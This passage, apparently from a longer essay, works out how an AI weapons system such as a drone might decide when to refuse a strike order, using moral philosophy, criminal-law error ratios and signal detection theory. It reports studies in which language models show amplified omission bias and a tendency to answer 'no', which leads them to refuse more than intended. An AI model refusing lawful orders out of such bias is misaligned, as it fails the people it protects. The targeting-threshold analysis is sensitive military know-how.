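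Philippa Foot used the distinction between killing and letting die to explain two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives as the origin of the trolley problem. In the first, a judge can stop rioters from killing five people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer away from five people on the track towards one. Foot thought the driver was permitted to turn but the judge was not permitted to frame the man. The judge chooses between killing one person and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way and should kill as few as possible. She argued that the cases differ because a right against interference is usually stronger than a right to help.

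Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, yet turning the trolley still seems permissible. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind, arguing that bystanders aren't entitled to turn the trolley onto a stranger because few would turn it onto themselves. William Fitzpatrick answered that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons to reduce the number of deaths remain.

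Even if the bystander may turn the trolley, the distinction between killing and letting die still matters to some degree. In Frances Kamm's version of the case, there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equally bad, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but turning it would clearly be wrong.

Warren Quinn offered a deeper defence, arguing that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he lost, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not that rights against harm must. Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that for anything to belong to someone, others must generally leave it alone, and its owner must generally be free to keep it even when someone else needs it more.

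Quinn also thought the distinction concerned how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. Police need less reason to enter a house than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Someone setting a refusal threshold is asking in advance what would justify firing, so the distinction applies. But an inquiry into a refusal that left a village undefended can't assume the refusal was a lesser wrong than a bad strike.

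### Rachels and Kagan

James Rachels compared a killing with an otherwise similar case of letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, so when a typical killing is worse, something else about it must be the reason.

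Shelly Kagan pointed out a flaw in this inference. Rachels assumed that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference in any other, but moral factors may interact instead of simply adding up. Two people who both want a child dead may be equally wicked, but a designer can infer little from that about the case of a drone and a convoy.

But Kagan also attacked the distinction itself. He argued that no definition both sorts cases the way people do and picks out something that matters morally. Under one proposed definition, a person merely allows a harm if it would have happened even without that person ever existing. Kagan imagines a new king who refuses food to his spendthrift younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the definition counts the king as a killer, though he only let his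 brother die.

This is a serious problem for the theory but a smaller one for weapons, because firing a missile at a family is killing on any plausible definition. The hard cases involve withdrawing protection. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 1993 that withdrawing aid counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and if the aid either needs continuing effort or hasn't yet taken effect. On that account, an army whose escort drone leaves a convoy over a legal doubt allows the harm that follows, while an intruder who hacks the drone to make it leave does something closer to killing.

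### The duty to protect

Few people would think it a minor wrong for parents to let their children die by not feeding them. A soldier's role, like a parent's, gives other people a claim to help. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* (2019) warns of fighters so conscious of the enemy's humanity that they forget the defenceless people behind them, whom they may have a moral obligation to protect by killing. A wrongful refusal can therefore wrong the people it leaves exposed. It is worse than a stranger's failure to help, because those people were relying on the protection.

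The duty to protect has limits, though. Parents must feed their children but may not kill a neighbour for food. Soldiers have more latitude, since the proportionality rule allows some civilian deaths, but they are not allowed to do whatever protection requires. Their role makes failing to protect more serious, but still not as serious as killing wrongly.

A related dispute is about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. The political theorist Michael Walzer discusses Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose task was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans might have come out shooting. Walzer thinks Richards was right, and that soldiers must take such precautions even when they are risky.

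McMahan describes the dominant view in just war theory similarly. On this view, soldiers who must choose between endangering civilians as a side effect and accepting a greater risk themselves should accept the greater risk, up to a point. Theorists disagree about where that point lies. McMahan contrasts this with the "priority of combatants", which denies that soldiers have to accept the greater risk. He adds that nobody could state such a doctrine precisely, because soldiers can't know the probabilities even approximately.

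Haque extends his criticism of simple balancing to the risks soldiers must accept. He holds that killing is worse than letting die, and that soldiers should therefore give more weight to a civilian they might kill than to a comrade they might fail to save.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) objects that the traditional view protects soldiers only because the mission needs them, as if their lives had no value of their own. The objection is fair, and Walzer's view would be more convincing if the limit on the risk soldiers must take came partly from what they are owed as people.

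An uncrewed drone has no life to save, and its designer isn't under fire. Any permission soldiers have to put their own survival first therefore doesn't apply to the drone's threshold. But the troops it protects still matter as people, so a designer can't treat their deaths merely as a setback to the mission.

### Does the distinction survive a threshold?

Suppose that, over a year, a fleet of drones with a strict threshold would wrongly kill two bystanders and fail to protect ten people, whom the enemy would then kill. With a looser threshold, the drones would wrongly kill five bystanders and fail to protect four people. The designer has to choose one of these thresholds, and either choice leads to both kinds of death. Some people conclude that the designer is like the driver in Foot's trolley problem, who kills someone on either track. If so, the looser threshold is better, because nine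 people die instead of twelve.

Woollard would accept part of this. People can object that a duty to rescue others puts their bodies at other people's service. That objection doesn't apply to a driverless car with no passengers, and making the car intervene demands no more of its programmers than making it stay out of the way. Similarly, watching an ambush and doing nothing is harder to excuse for an uncrewed drone than for a soldier.

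But Woollard doesn't think delegation removes the protection against being harmed. In one of her cases, a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard thinks the car must stop, just as a human driver would have to, and that the pedestrian's right against being harmed best explains why. Kamm also argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status in the same way a person can.

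This reply is stronger than the argument it answers. In the example, five bystanders would die from the army's own missiles under the looser threshold, while the other four would die from the enemy's weapons. Choosing the threshold months earlier doesn't make the enemy's attacks the army's. The designer is closer to Foot's judge, who knows that rioters will kill if he does not, although the judge intends the innocent man's death and the designer only foresees the bystanders' deaths. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids also caution against treating a choice programmed in advance as a trolley problem.

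As an exception, deaths from killing wrongly and from failing to protect should count equally when the same people face both risks. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, consider a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from one population. Each member is twice as likely to die if nobody acts, so each would want the decision-maker to act. That reasoning doesn't justify most strikes, because one group bears the risk and another benefits, as when a strike on an ammunition truck endangers nearby villagers to protect a distant convoy. It does apply to a gun that defends a base against rockets if its mistakes would kill only members of the same garrison, since everyone there has reason to want the threshold that leads to the fewest deaths.

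For most other strikes, a wrongful killing should count for more than a failure to protect, but the difference should probably be smaller than when the person killed is a civilian bystander. None of these philosophers says how large the difference should be. In the example, loosening the threshold kills three more bystanders and saves six other people, so it is still the better choice unless a wrongful killing counts more than twice as much as a failure to protect.

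People who supervise a drone can't always claim that they merely allowed a strike. Quinn imagines a passenger on a train heading to rescue five people. The passenger sees someone on the track and could stop the train, but lets it run to save the five. Quinn calls this killing, because the train is acting for the passenger. By the same reasoning, a commander who could veto a strike but lets it proceed to protect a convoy is also killing. Woollard adds that a driver too distracted to swerve does harm too, without intending anything, and the same may be true of an officer who isn't watching the screen.

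The developer's responsibility also continues after the drone enters service. Jason Hanna discusses someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim in the afternoon. Intuitively, the poisoner must warn the victim even if they could use that time to save five strangers from drowning instead. A developer who learns that deployed drones fire too readily has a similarly strong duty to fix or recall them.

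### Omission bias in people

The feeling that killing is worse than failing to protect may partly be a mistake. Psychologists use the term omission bias for a tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Ritov and Baron tested for it by telling 53 undergraduates about a hypothetical disease that kills 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it but has fatal side effects. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects that they thought a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme.

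Anyone trying only to minimise deaths would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000 children. Only 9% of the students accepted that many, while 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine. When the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted the maximum. Ritov and Baron say most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

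In a second experiment, with 28 students, the average limit was about 5.5 in 10,000 for vaccinating their own child and 5.75 for supporting a law. The choice about one's own child is more revealing because the same child faces both risks, so there is no second victim whose rights could justify accepting the greater one. Some people evidently prefer inaction even when the usual moral reasons for it are absent, which is a reason to trust intuitions about the size of the gap a little less.

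The students also became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but that no test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same. Staff might react to a drone in the same way if its display listed facts the drone couldn't establish, even if its probability estimate already accounted for that uncertainty.

Some commanders may favour action over inaction. Ritov and Baron note that people in positions of responsibility can be biased towards acting. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccine studies show any preference for omission, or any bias.

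### Omission bias in language models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested language models in four studies and compared them with people in the first three:

- The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.
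- The second, with 474 people, found the same preference. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. A preprint of the paper gives GPT-4o as an exception.
- The third, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and found both biases in the models again. The human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.
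- The fourth compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and Cheung and colleagues concluded that this training was the likely source.

These results are suggestive, but developers have since replaced the models involved, and civilian dilemmas don't include a commander's order, which might push a model towards obeying. Such tests are also fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' answers. Researchers can also remove refusals from the results, although a drone that declines to choose has in practice held its fire. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), models sometimes declined to choose, and the researchers prompted them again to pick an option.

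If a military model had this bias, it would wrongly refuse more orders than its designer intended. If the designer had already given wrongful killings extra weight when setting the threshold, the bias would count that weight a second time. The bias towards "no" could be worse, because a model might answer "no" to both "Should the drone fire?" and "Should the drone hold fire?"

A safer design would ask the model only how likely the strike is to be unlawful, and let ordinary software compare the answer with the threshold. Testers should also ask how likely the strike is to be lawful, and check that the two answers add up to 100%. They would still need to compare the estimates with cases whose answers they know, since a model biased towards inaction might overstate the probability that a strike is unlawful.

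## From a ratio of errors to a required confidence

Moral arguments support giving a wrongful killing extra weight but don't determine how much, and software that compares an estimate with a threshold must be given a number. Criminal lawyers have argued about a similar number for centuries. A drone that obeys an unlawful order is like a court that convicts an innocent person, because both act when they should have held back. Refusing a lawful order is like acquitting a guilty person.

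### Blackstone's ten and its rivals

In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects many other versions of this ratio. Moses Maimonides, a twelfth-century Jewish legal theorist, preferred acquitting a thousand guilty people to executing one innocent person. The English chief justice John Fortescue put the number at twenty in 1471, Matthew Hale at five in the seventeenth century, and Benjamin Franklin at a hundred. American military courts endorsed five in 1951 and dropped to one in 1957.

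Volokh's survey is partly a joke and gives no calculation behind any of these numbers. Maimonides, however, was strict because he thought that courts willing to execute people on less than certain proof would accept weaker and weaker evidence, until they were convicting on a judge's whim. His reasoning supports a high number, though not a thousand in particular.

Modern courts avoid defining "reasonable doubt" but readily endorse exact ratios comparing the two errors, which Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find curious. In national surveys of more than 12,000 people, described in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, most Americans rated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad. They might answer differently about air strikes, but a military can't assume that its public agrees with Blackstone.

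### The break-even rule

Suppose one wrongful refusal costs 1 unit, one wrongful compliance costs R units, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful. If the system obeys, the expected cost is p × R. If it refuses, the expected cost is 1 − p. Refusing is therefore better when

p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + R).

Let R be how many times worse it is to obey an unlawful order than to refuse a lawful one. The system refuses when the probability that an order is unlawful exceeds 1/(1 + R). If R is 10, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the system needs about 91% confidence that an order is lawful before it obeys.

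| Cost ratio (R) | Refuse if the chance of unlawfulness exceeds | Confidence needed to obey | A drone that estimates a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 50% | Fires |
| **10** | 9.1% | 90.9% | Holds fire |
| **100** | 1.0% | 99.0% | Holds fire |

The required confidence applies to the most doubtful order the system will still obey. If most orders are 99% likely to be lawful, far fewer than 9% of the strikes the system carries out will be unlawful.

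The rule also works when correct decisions have values of their own. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe (1971) works through a version that the legal scholars John Kaplan and Alan Cullison had proposed for juries. In his example, convicting a guilty person scores 1, acquitting an innocent person 2/3, acquitting a guilty person 1/2 and convicting an innocent person 0. A wrongful conviction therefore scores 2/3 of a point lower than a correct acquittal, and a wrongful acquittal scores 1/2 a point lower than a correct conviction. R is 2/3 divided by 1/2, or 4/3, and the jury should convict once the probability of guilt passes 4/7, about 57%. A drone's designer should likewise compare each error with the result of the right decision in the same case, so deaths that would happen whether or not the drone fired don't count toward either error.

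R can change within minutes, as it does with the man digging beside a road. Suppose the designer judges that killing a farmer is twice as bad as failing to save a soldier. While the convoy approaches, sparing a bomber leads to one soldier's death on average, so R is 2 and the threshold is 33%. The drone holds fire while there is a 40% chance that the man is a farmer, and fires when he lays a wire and the chance falls to 10%. After the convoy stops, sparing a bomber leads to only 0.05 soldier deaths on average. R rises to 40, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the drone holds fire again. Haque's standard gave the same three answers.

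### Counting errors and weighing them

Blackstone compared numbers of people, while R compares how bad the errors are. Many lawyers have taken his ten-to-one ratio to mean that jurors should convict at 91% certainty, expecting ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that this expectation is wrong because a 91% standard can produce any ratio of errors, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can identify them. For military orders, the corresponding factors are the base rate and the system's discriminability.

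Suppose two drone fleets each receive 1,000 orders. Both use an R of 10 and refuse above 9%, and both make accurate estimates.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders the fleet obeys** | 900, each with a 1% chance of being unlawful | 900, each with an 8% chance |
| **Orders the fleet refuses** | 100, each with a 50% chance | 100, each with a 90% chance |
| **Wrongful compliance** | 9 | 72 |
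| **Wrongful refusals** | 50 | 10 |

Fleet A makes more than five wrongful refusals for each wrongful compliance. At the same threshold, fleet B makes about seven wrongful compliances for each wrongful refusal. An inspector who wanted fleet B to match Blackstone's ratio might lower its threshold to 7%. The fleet would then refuse all 1,000 orders, including 838 lawful ones. The total harm, measured in wrongful refusals, would rise from 730 to 838. Better evidence about the 900 doubtful orders would help fleet B, but a lower threshold would not.

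Blackstone's maxim can still guide the choice of R. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) interprets such ratios as judges' estimates of how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. If ten guilty people going free is better than one innocent person suffering, a wrongful conviction must be more than ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. That gives a minimum for R, but it doesn't predict how many errors of each kind a court will make.

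### Objections from criminal law

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that public applause had been "set up to auction", with each writer bidding a higher number than the last. The final bidders would convict nobody without absolute certainty, which Bentham said meant nobody could be punished at all. Similarly, if a drone's designer keeps raising R, the threshold for refusal approaches zero and the drone refuses every order. Well before that point, there would be too little evidence to establish the required confidence. An R of 1,000 requires 99.9% confidence, and establishing that by testing would take about 3,000 similar orders without an unlawful one. Anyone who proposes a very high R should have to say which lawful strikes it would prevent.

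The philosopher Larry Laudan wants to replace inherited ratios with measured harms. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018), he estimates that a wrongly acquitted serial offender will commit 1.2 more serious crimes in the next three years. He counts 2.2 harms from a wrongful conviction, one to the prisoner and 1.2 from the real criminal, who is still free. The break-even rule then requires 65% confidence to convict a serial offender and 85% to convict a first-time offender, who he says reoffends a third as often. He would therefore lower the standard of proof for serial offenders.

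Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, replies that nobody can know the true error rates, because most cases offer no independent test of guilt, and that Laudan's estimates of harm are little better than guesses. A more specific problem with the estimates is that the real criminal is also free after a correct acquittal, so those 1.2 crimes belong in the calculation only if an acquittal would restart the search. Without them, the formula would allow serial offenders to be convicted at 45% confidence, when they are more likely innocent than guilty. This absurd result comes from treating years of wrongful imprisonment as no worse than one violent crime. Treating them as five times worse raises the required confidence to 81%.

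Laudan's method is still useful for military systems, because it makes a designer write down what a spared target is likely to do. His point that convicting the wrong person leaves the real criminal free sometimes applies too. At Kunduz, the gunship crew hit the hospital and left the Taliban's building alone. Findley would rather improve accuracy, which can reduce both kinds of error, than move the standard of proof. Improving accuracy is the better use of effort, but even a more accurate system needs a threshold.

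A review of Laudan's earlier book *The Law's Flaws* reports his estimate that wrongful acquittals do 4.7 times as much harm in total as wrongful convictions. Even if he is right, this doesn't show the standard of proof is too high. In fleet B, wrongful compliance does 72 times as much harm in total as wrongful refusal, yet lowering the threshold makes matters worse.

Daniel Epps, a law professor, objects to judging errors one case at a time. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), he argues that favouring acquittal might even hurt innocent defendants. If acquitting more guilty people leads to more crime, courts will try more people, and the number of innocent people convicted could rise even if each innocent defendant's risk of conviction falls. Legislators might also lengthen sentences to make up for fewer convictions, and innocent prisoners would serve those longer sentences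 too.

Joel Johnson replied that many of the pressures Epps described would exist whichever way courts leaned. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur argued that being convicted at all harms a person's well-being far more than a longer sentence does. Epps replied in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), conceding that he hadn't shown that the principle harms innocent people overall. He kept the narrower claim that the harm from single errors can't determine the best rule for a whole system.

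That claim seems right, and it matters for weapons. If a drone refuses a strike, commanders might assign the strike to a crewed aircraft that has no such check. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal might park more rocket launchers beside homes. Either response would make a strict threshold protect fewer civilians than the formula implies. But these effects are as speculative as the ones Epps described, so they are a reason to monitor a threshold in use rather than to abandon the calculation.

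Tribe objected to stating the number at all. A jury that convicts despite an acknowledged 1-in-20 chance of innocence tells the defendant that it would rather run that risk than demand more proof. Tribe feared that people who saw courts do this openly would take the sacrifice of innocent people less seriously. He accepted that any system makes mistakes, but thought tolerating them was very different from telling juries to aim for a certain rate of error.

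He also suspected that the formula might not give a single threshold. A wrongful conviction may be worse if the jury had serious doubts, so the harm from an error can depend on the probability of guilt. In the simple case Tribe described, this produces a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* answers that only one can lie between 0 and 1. The net benefit of convicting is negative when guilt is impossible and positive when it is certain, so a quadratic curve can cross zero only once between those points.

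Jurors can leave their doubts unquantified, but software that compares a probability with a threshold contains a number whether or not anyone publishes it. If the standard is written only in words, whoever turns those words into a number makes the choice. Judges surveyed for *Legal Standards by the Numbers* attached widely varying figures to standards such as probable cause. Tribe had more hope for mathematics in making rules than in deciding individual cases, and he wanted lawmakers, not jurors, to weigh the errors. A threshold that people set before a mission fits that division well. His worry about callousness still applies to crews, who could get used to seeing "8% chance unlawful" on a screen just before a missile launches.

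### From verdicts to strikes

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen compared Blackstone's maxim to giving soldiers bad guns on the grounds that it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. The comparison is fair if the system's estimates are poor, but a good refusal threshold stops only the doubtful shots instead of missing at random as a bad gun does. Stephen also wrote that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing", which is a good reason not to use the same R for every target.

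Several differences between trials and strikes affect R. A strike can't be undone, whereas an appeal court can free a wrongly convicted prisoner or order a new trial. This difference favours a higher R for strikes. Blackstone's principle became prominent, according to Epps, partly because death was then the only penalty for many crimes. Modern courts can impose lighter sentences, but a missile strike has no equivalent option. A spared target may attack within minutes, though, which favours a lower R. Guilty defendants can reoffend too, but courts mainly judge past acts and have other ways to prevent new ones.

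Courts also have months to gather evidence, and the facts of the crime don't change in the meantime. A drone may have 20 minutes, during which villagers can walk up to the truck. Lack of time makes the drone's estimates worse without making a wrongful killing any less bad, so it doesn't justify a lower R. Delay reduces R only if waiting would cause deaths.

### Traditions that favour action

In many countries, someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that an attacker is about to kill them may lawfully use deadly force, and the law doesn't require them to be 91% confident. Holding back could get them killed, which brings R close to 1, and the law also allows for fear and for having only seconds to decide. Those allowances don't apply to an uncrewed drone itself, though the danger to anyone it is defending still counts.

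Courts have also been less strict about confining people with serious mental illness. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat wrongful commitment as much worse than wrongful release. According to Volokh, Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that family and friends would help correct mistakes, and that a person left without treatment isn't truly free.

Quarantine goes further. Suppose 20 travellers each have a 5% chance of carrying a dangerous disease. Confining all of them means confining 19 healthy people on average, which makes sense only if wrongly confining someone is less than 1/19 as bad as releasing an infected person. That can easily be true, because a healthy traveller loses two weeks and then goes home.

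Some military actions are that mild or that easy to reverse, though no missile strike is. If a commander orders the drone to follow the ammunition truck instead of destroying it, the main harms of a mistake are wasted fuel and some loss of privacy for the villagers. The drone could reasonably obey that order with far less confidence than it would need to fire.

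## Setting the threshold and the range for asking a human

Under the break-even rule, a system refuses an order when the chance that the order is unlawful exceeds 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost ratio. Given how well the system tells lawful orders from unlawful ones and how common unlawful orders are, signal detection theory predicts how many lawful orders it will refuse and how many unlawful ones it will obey.

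### Scores that overlap

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how a receiver picks out a signal on a noisy channel. Psychologists then used it to study how people decide whether they have seen a faint light or heard a faint sound, and David Green and John Swets set it out in a classic textbook in 1966. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone on a foggy street who thinks a person may be approaching. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline add to the evidence. The total is usually higher when somebody is there, but it is sometimes high on an empty street or low when a person is approaching.

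A system that checks orders can likewise combine what it knows about each order into a score, which rises with the evidence that the order is unlawful. On a graph, the scores of lawful orders form one bell-shaped curve, and those of unlawful orders form another further to the right. Where the curves overlap, some lawful orders score higher than some unlawful ones.

Discriminability (d', or "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and the system does no better than chance. The criterion is the score above which the system refuses. Lowering it stops more unlawful orders but also more lawful ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unlawful orders refused against the share of lawful orders refused, for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the system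 along its ROC curve, while raising the whole curve requires better evidence or better judgment.

Swets later applied the theory to medicine and other fields. In a mammogram example from Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, a radiologist who acts when the chance of cancer exceeds 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 cancers but alarms 50 healthy women. These figures are enough to calculate d':

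d' = z(share of cancers caught) − z(share of healthy women alarmed),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The result is about 1.7 at the first threshold and 1.6 at the second. So the radiologist finds 15 more cancers by being readier to raise the alarm, and reads the scans no better than before.

### A thousand orders

Suppose a system receives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful. The scores of lawful orders average 0 and those of unlawful orders average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d' is 2.

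The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more likely an unlawful order is to produce it than a lawful one. Because lawful orders outnumber unlawful ones 49 to 1, an order whose score has a likelihood ratio of 49 is equally likely to be either. If both errors were equally bad, the system should refuse above that point. If wrongful compliance is R times as bad, it should refuse when

likelihood ratio > 49/R.

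This is the break-even rule in another form. With these two curves, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(2x − 2), so the system refuses when

x > 1 + ln(49/R)/2.

When R is 10, the natural logarithm of 49/R is 1.59, which puts the criterion at 1.79. About 36 of the 980 lawful orders (3.6%) score above 1.79, and about 8 of the 20 unlawful orders (42%) score below it.

| Cost ratio (R) | d' | Criterion | Lawful orders refused | Unlawful orders obeyed | Share of refusals that are wrongful |
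|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 2.95 | 2 | 17 | 31% |
| **10** | 2 | 1.79 | 36 | 8 | 75% |
| **100** | 2 | 0.64 | 255 | 2 | 93% |
| **10** | 3 | 2.03 | 21 | 3 | 55% |

With an R of 1, the check is almost useless. The system makes about 18 errors, compared with 20 if it obeyed every order. Raising R from 10 to 100 cuts wrongful compliances from 8 to 2 but adds 219 wrongful refusals. Raising d' from 2 to 3 reduces both kinds of error. At an R of 10, it cuts the total harm from the equivalent of 119 wrongful refusals to 54.

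### Why most refusals are wrongful

In the second row of the table, three refusals in four are wrongful, even though the system uses the best threshold for its cost ratio. It refuses only a small share of lawful orders, but lawful orders are so common that these refusals outnumber the unlawful orders it catches. If half of the 1,000 orders were unlawful, the same threshold would stop 18 lawful orders and 291 unlawful ones, and only 6% of refusals would be wrongful.

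A commander who finds that most refusals were mistakes may reasonably suspect a fault and ask for the system to refuse less often. But with a d' of 2, setting the criterion so that two-thirds of refusals were correct would let about 16 of the 20 unlawful orders through. Before accepting that, the commander should see an estimate of how many unlawful orders the system now stops.

Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face the same conflict. They should stop bags on slight evidence because a missed bomb is so terrible, but they should demand strong evidence because bombs are so rare. People apparently choose a criterion badly when one of the two possibilities is rare, which is a good reason to have commanders and lawyers choose R and let software calculate the criterion.

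### Changing the instructions

Developers often try to make a language model more careful by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested the effect of this by giving 13 models the same safe and unsafe civilian requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts varied in whether they stressed refusing, answering, or asking for clarification, and in whether they were vague or spelled out what to do in doubtful cases.

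The prompts changed the models' willingness to refuse much more than their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Average d', which measures that ability, was 2.36 under vague prompts and 2.41 under the most detailed ones, a difference that could be chance, but the criterion, or threshold for refusing, fell clearly. A model with these average values would refuse 80% of unsafe requests under the most detailed prompts, up from 75%, and 5.8% of safe requests, up from 4.6%. A military that adds "respect the law of armed conflict" to a system prompt should expect more refusals of both kinds and little improvement in telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

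The choice of model mattered far more. Estimates of d' ranged from about 1 to about 4, with 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both of those estimates come from at most 30 requests per model, so the difference between them means little, but they suggest that a d' of 2 or 3 is realistic for written requests. A drone that has to interpret video could do much worse.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single accuracy figure can hide which error a model makes. On a test of whether to call a software tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. An army comparing two such models on accuracy alone might choose the one that makes the more dangerous errors.

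Dong and colleagues also shifted several models' criteria by adjusting their internal activations, without a significant change in discriminability. Making models readier to act raised accuracy if they had been too reluctant and lowered it if they had been too ready. So a designer can correct a model's leaning without retraining it from scratch, but only after measuring which way it leans. The designer also has to repeat the measurement for every update, because two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned in opposite directions, one reluctant to act and the other too willing.

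### When to ask

A system that can reach a human can ask about a doubtful order instead of obeying or refusing it. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that recognises patterns should decline to decide. Researchers now call this the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if both kinds of error are equally bad and declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should decide alone only when it is more than 80% sure.

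Unequal errors shift this range. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1, a wrongful compliance costs 10 and asking a human costs 0.2, which covers the officer's time and the harm from a short delay. Suppose also that the human always gives the right answer. For an order with a probability p of being unlawful, the expected costs are

- 10p for obeying,
- 1 − p for refusing,
- 0.2 for asking.

To minimize expected loss, the system should obey when p is below 2%, refuse when p is above 80%, and ask a human in between. More generally, if asking carries a loss of a, the system should ask when p is between a/R and 1 − a. This range disappears once a reaches R/(1 + R), which is 0.91 when R is 10 but only 0.5 when R is 1. The worse wrongful compliance is compared with wrongful refusal, the greater the loss the system should accept in order to ask.

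In the example of 1,000 orders with a d' of 2, the system would obey 828 orders on its own, refuse one and send 171 to a human. About 16 of those 171 would be unlawful, and the human would catch them all. The system would still obey three unlawful orders without asking, but it would wrongly refuse almost none. The total penalty would fall from 119 to 66, with just over half of the 66 coming from asking the human.

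Officers make mistakes, and more often in some kinds of case than others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) therefore compares the machine with the particular expert it would ask. When all errors are equally bad, the machine should defer if the expert is more likely than it is to be right about the case at hand. The expert may also know things the machine doesn't, such as the contents of an intercepted phone call. But if the machine is unsure whether a blur in the video is a child, an officer looking at the same video may be no better able to tell, in which case asking only adds delay.

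Mozannar and Sontag also give a reason to train the machine and its rule for deferring together. A machine trained alone learns to do fairly well on every kind of case, including those the expert handles easily. If it is trained with the rule, it can specialize in cases the expert finds hard. For this joint training, developers need a record of what the experts decided and which decisions were correct. Armed forces may have few such records for doubtful strikes, and a record of one officer's judgment is of limited use when another is on duty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with changing experts.

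### Lost links, slow answers and automatic approval

The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 orders when the arrangement breaks down.

| Arrangement | Lawful orders refused | Unlawful orders obeyed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The human always answers correctly** | 0 | 3 | 66 |
| **No link; the system uses the break-even threshold** | 36 | 8 | 119 |
| **No link; the system refuses every doubtful order** | 155 | 3 | 187 |
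| **No link; the system obeys every doubtful order** | 0 | 19 | 190 |
| **The human approves everything** | 0 | 19 | 224 |

If the link is jammed, it is better for the drone to go back to the break-even threshold of about 9%, obeying orders with an estimated risk between 2% and 9% and refusing those between 9% and 80%. The designer has to build in this second threshold before the mission, because a drone without a link can't receive a new one. Treating the human's silence as a no, or as a yes, would be a poor rule, since in this example either one leads to almost as great a loss as the 200 from obeying every order.

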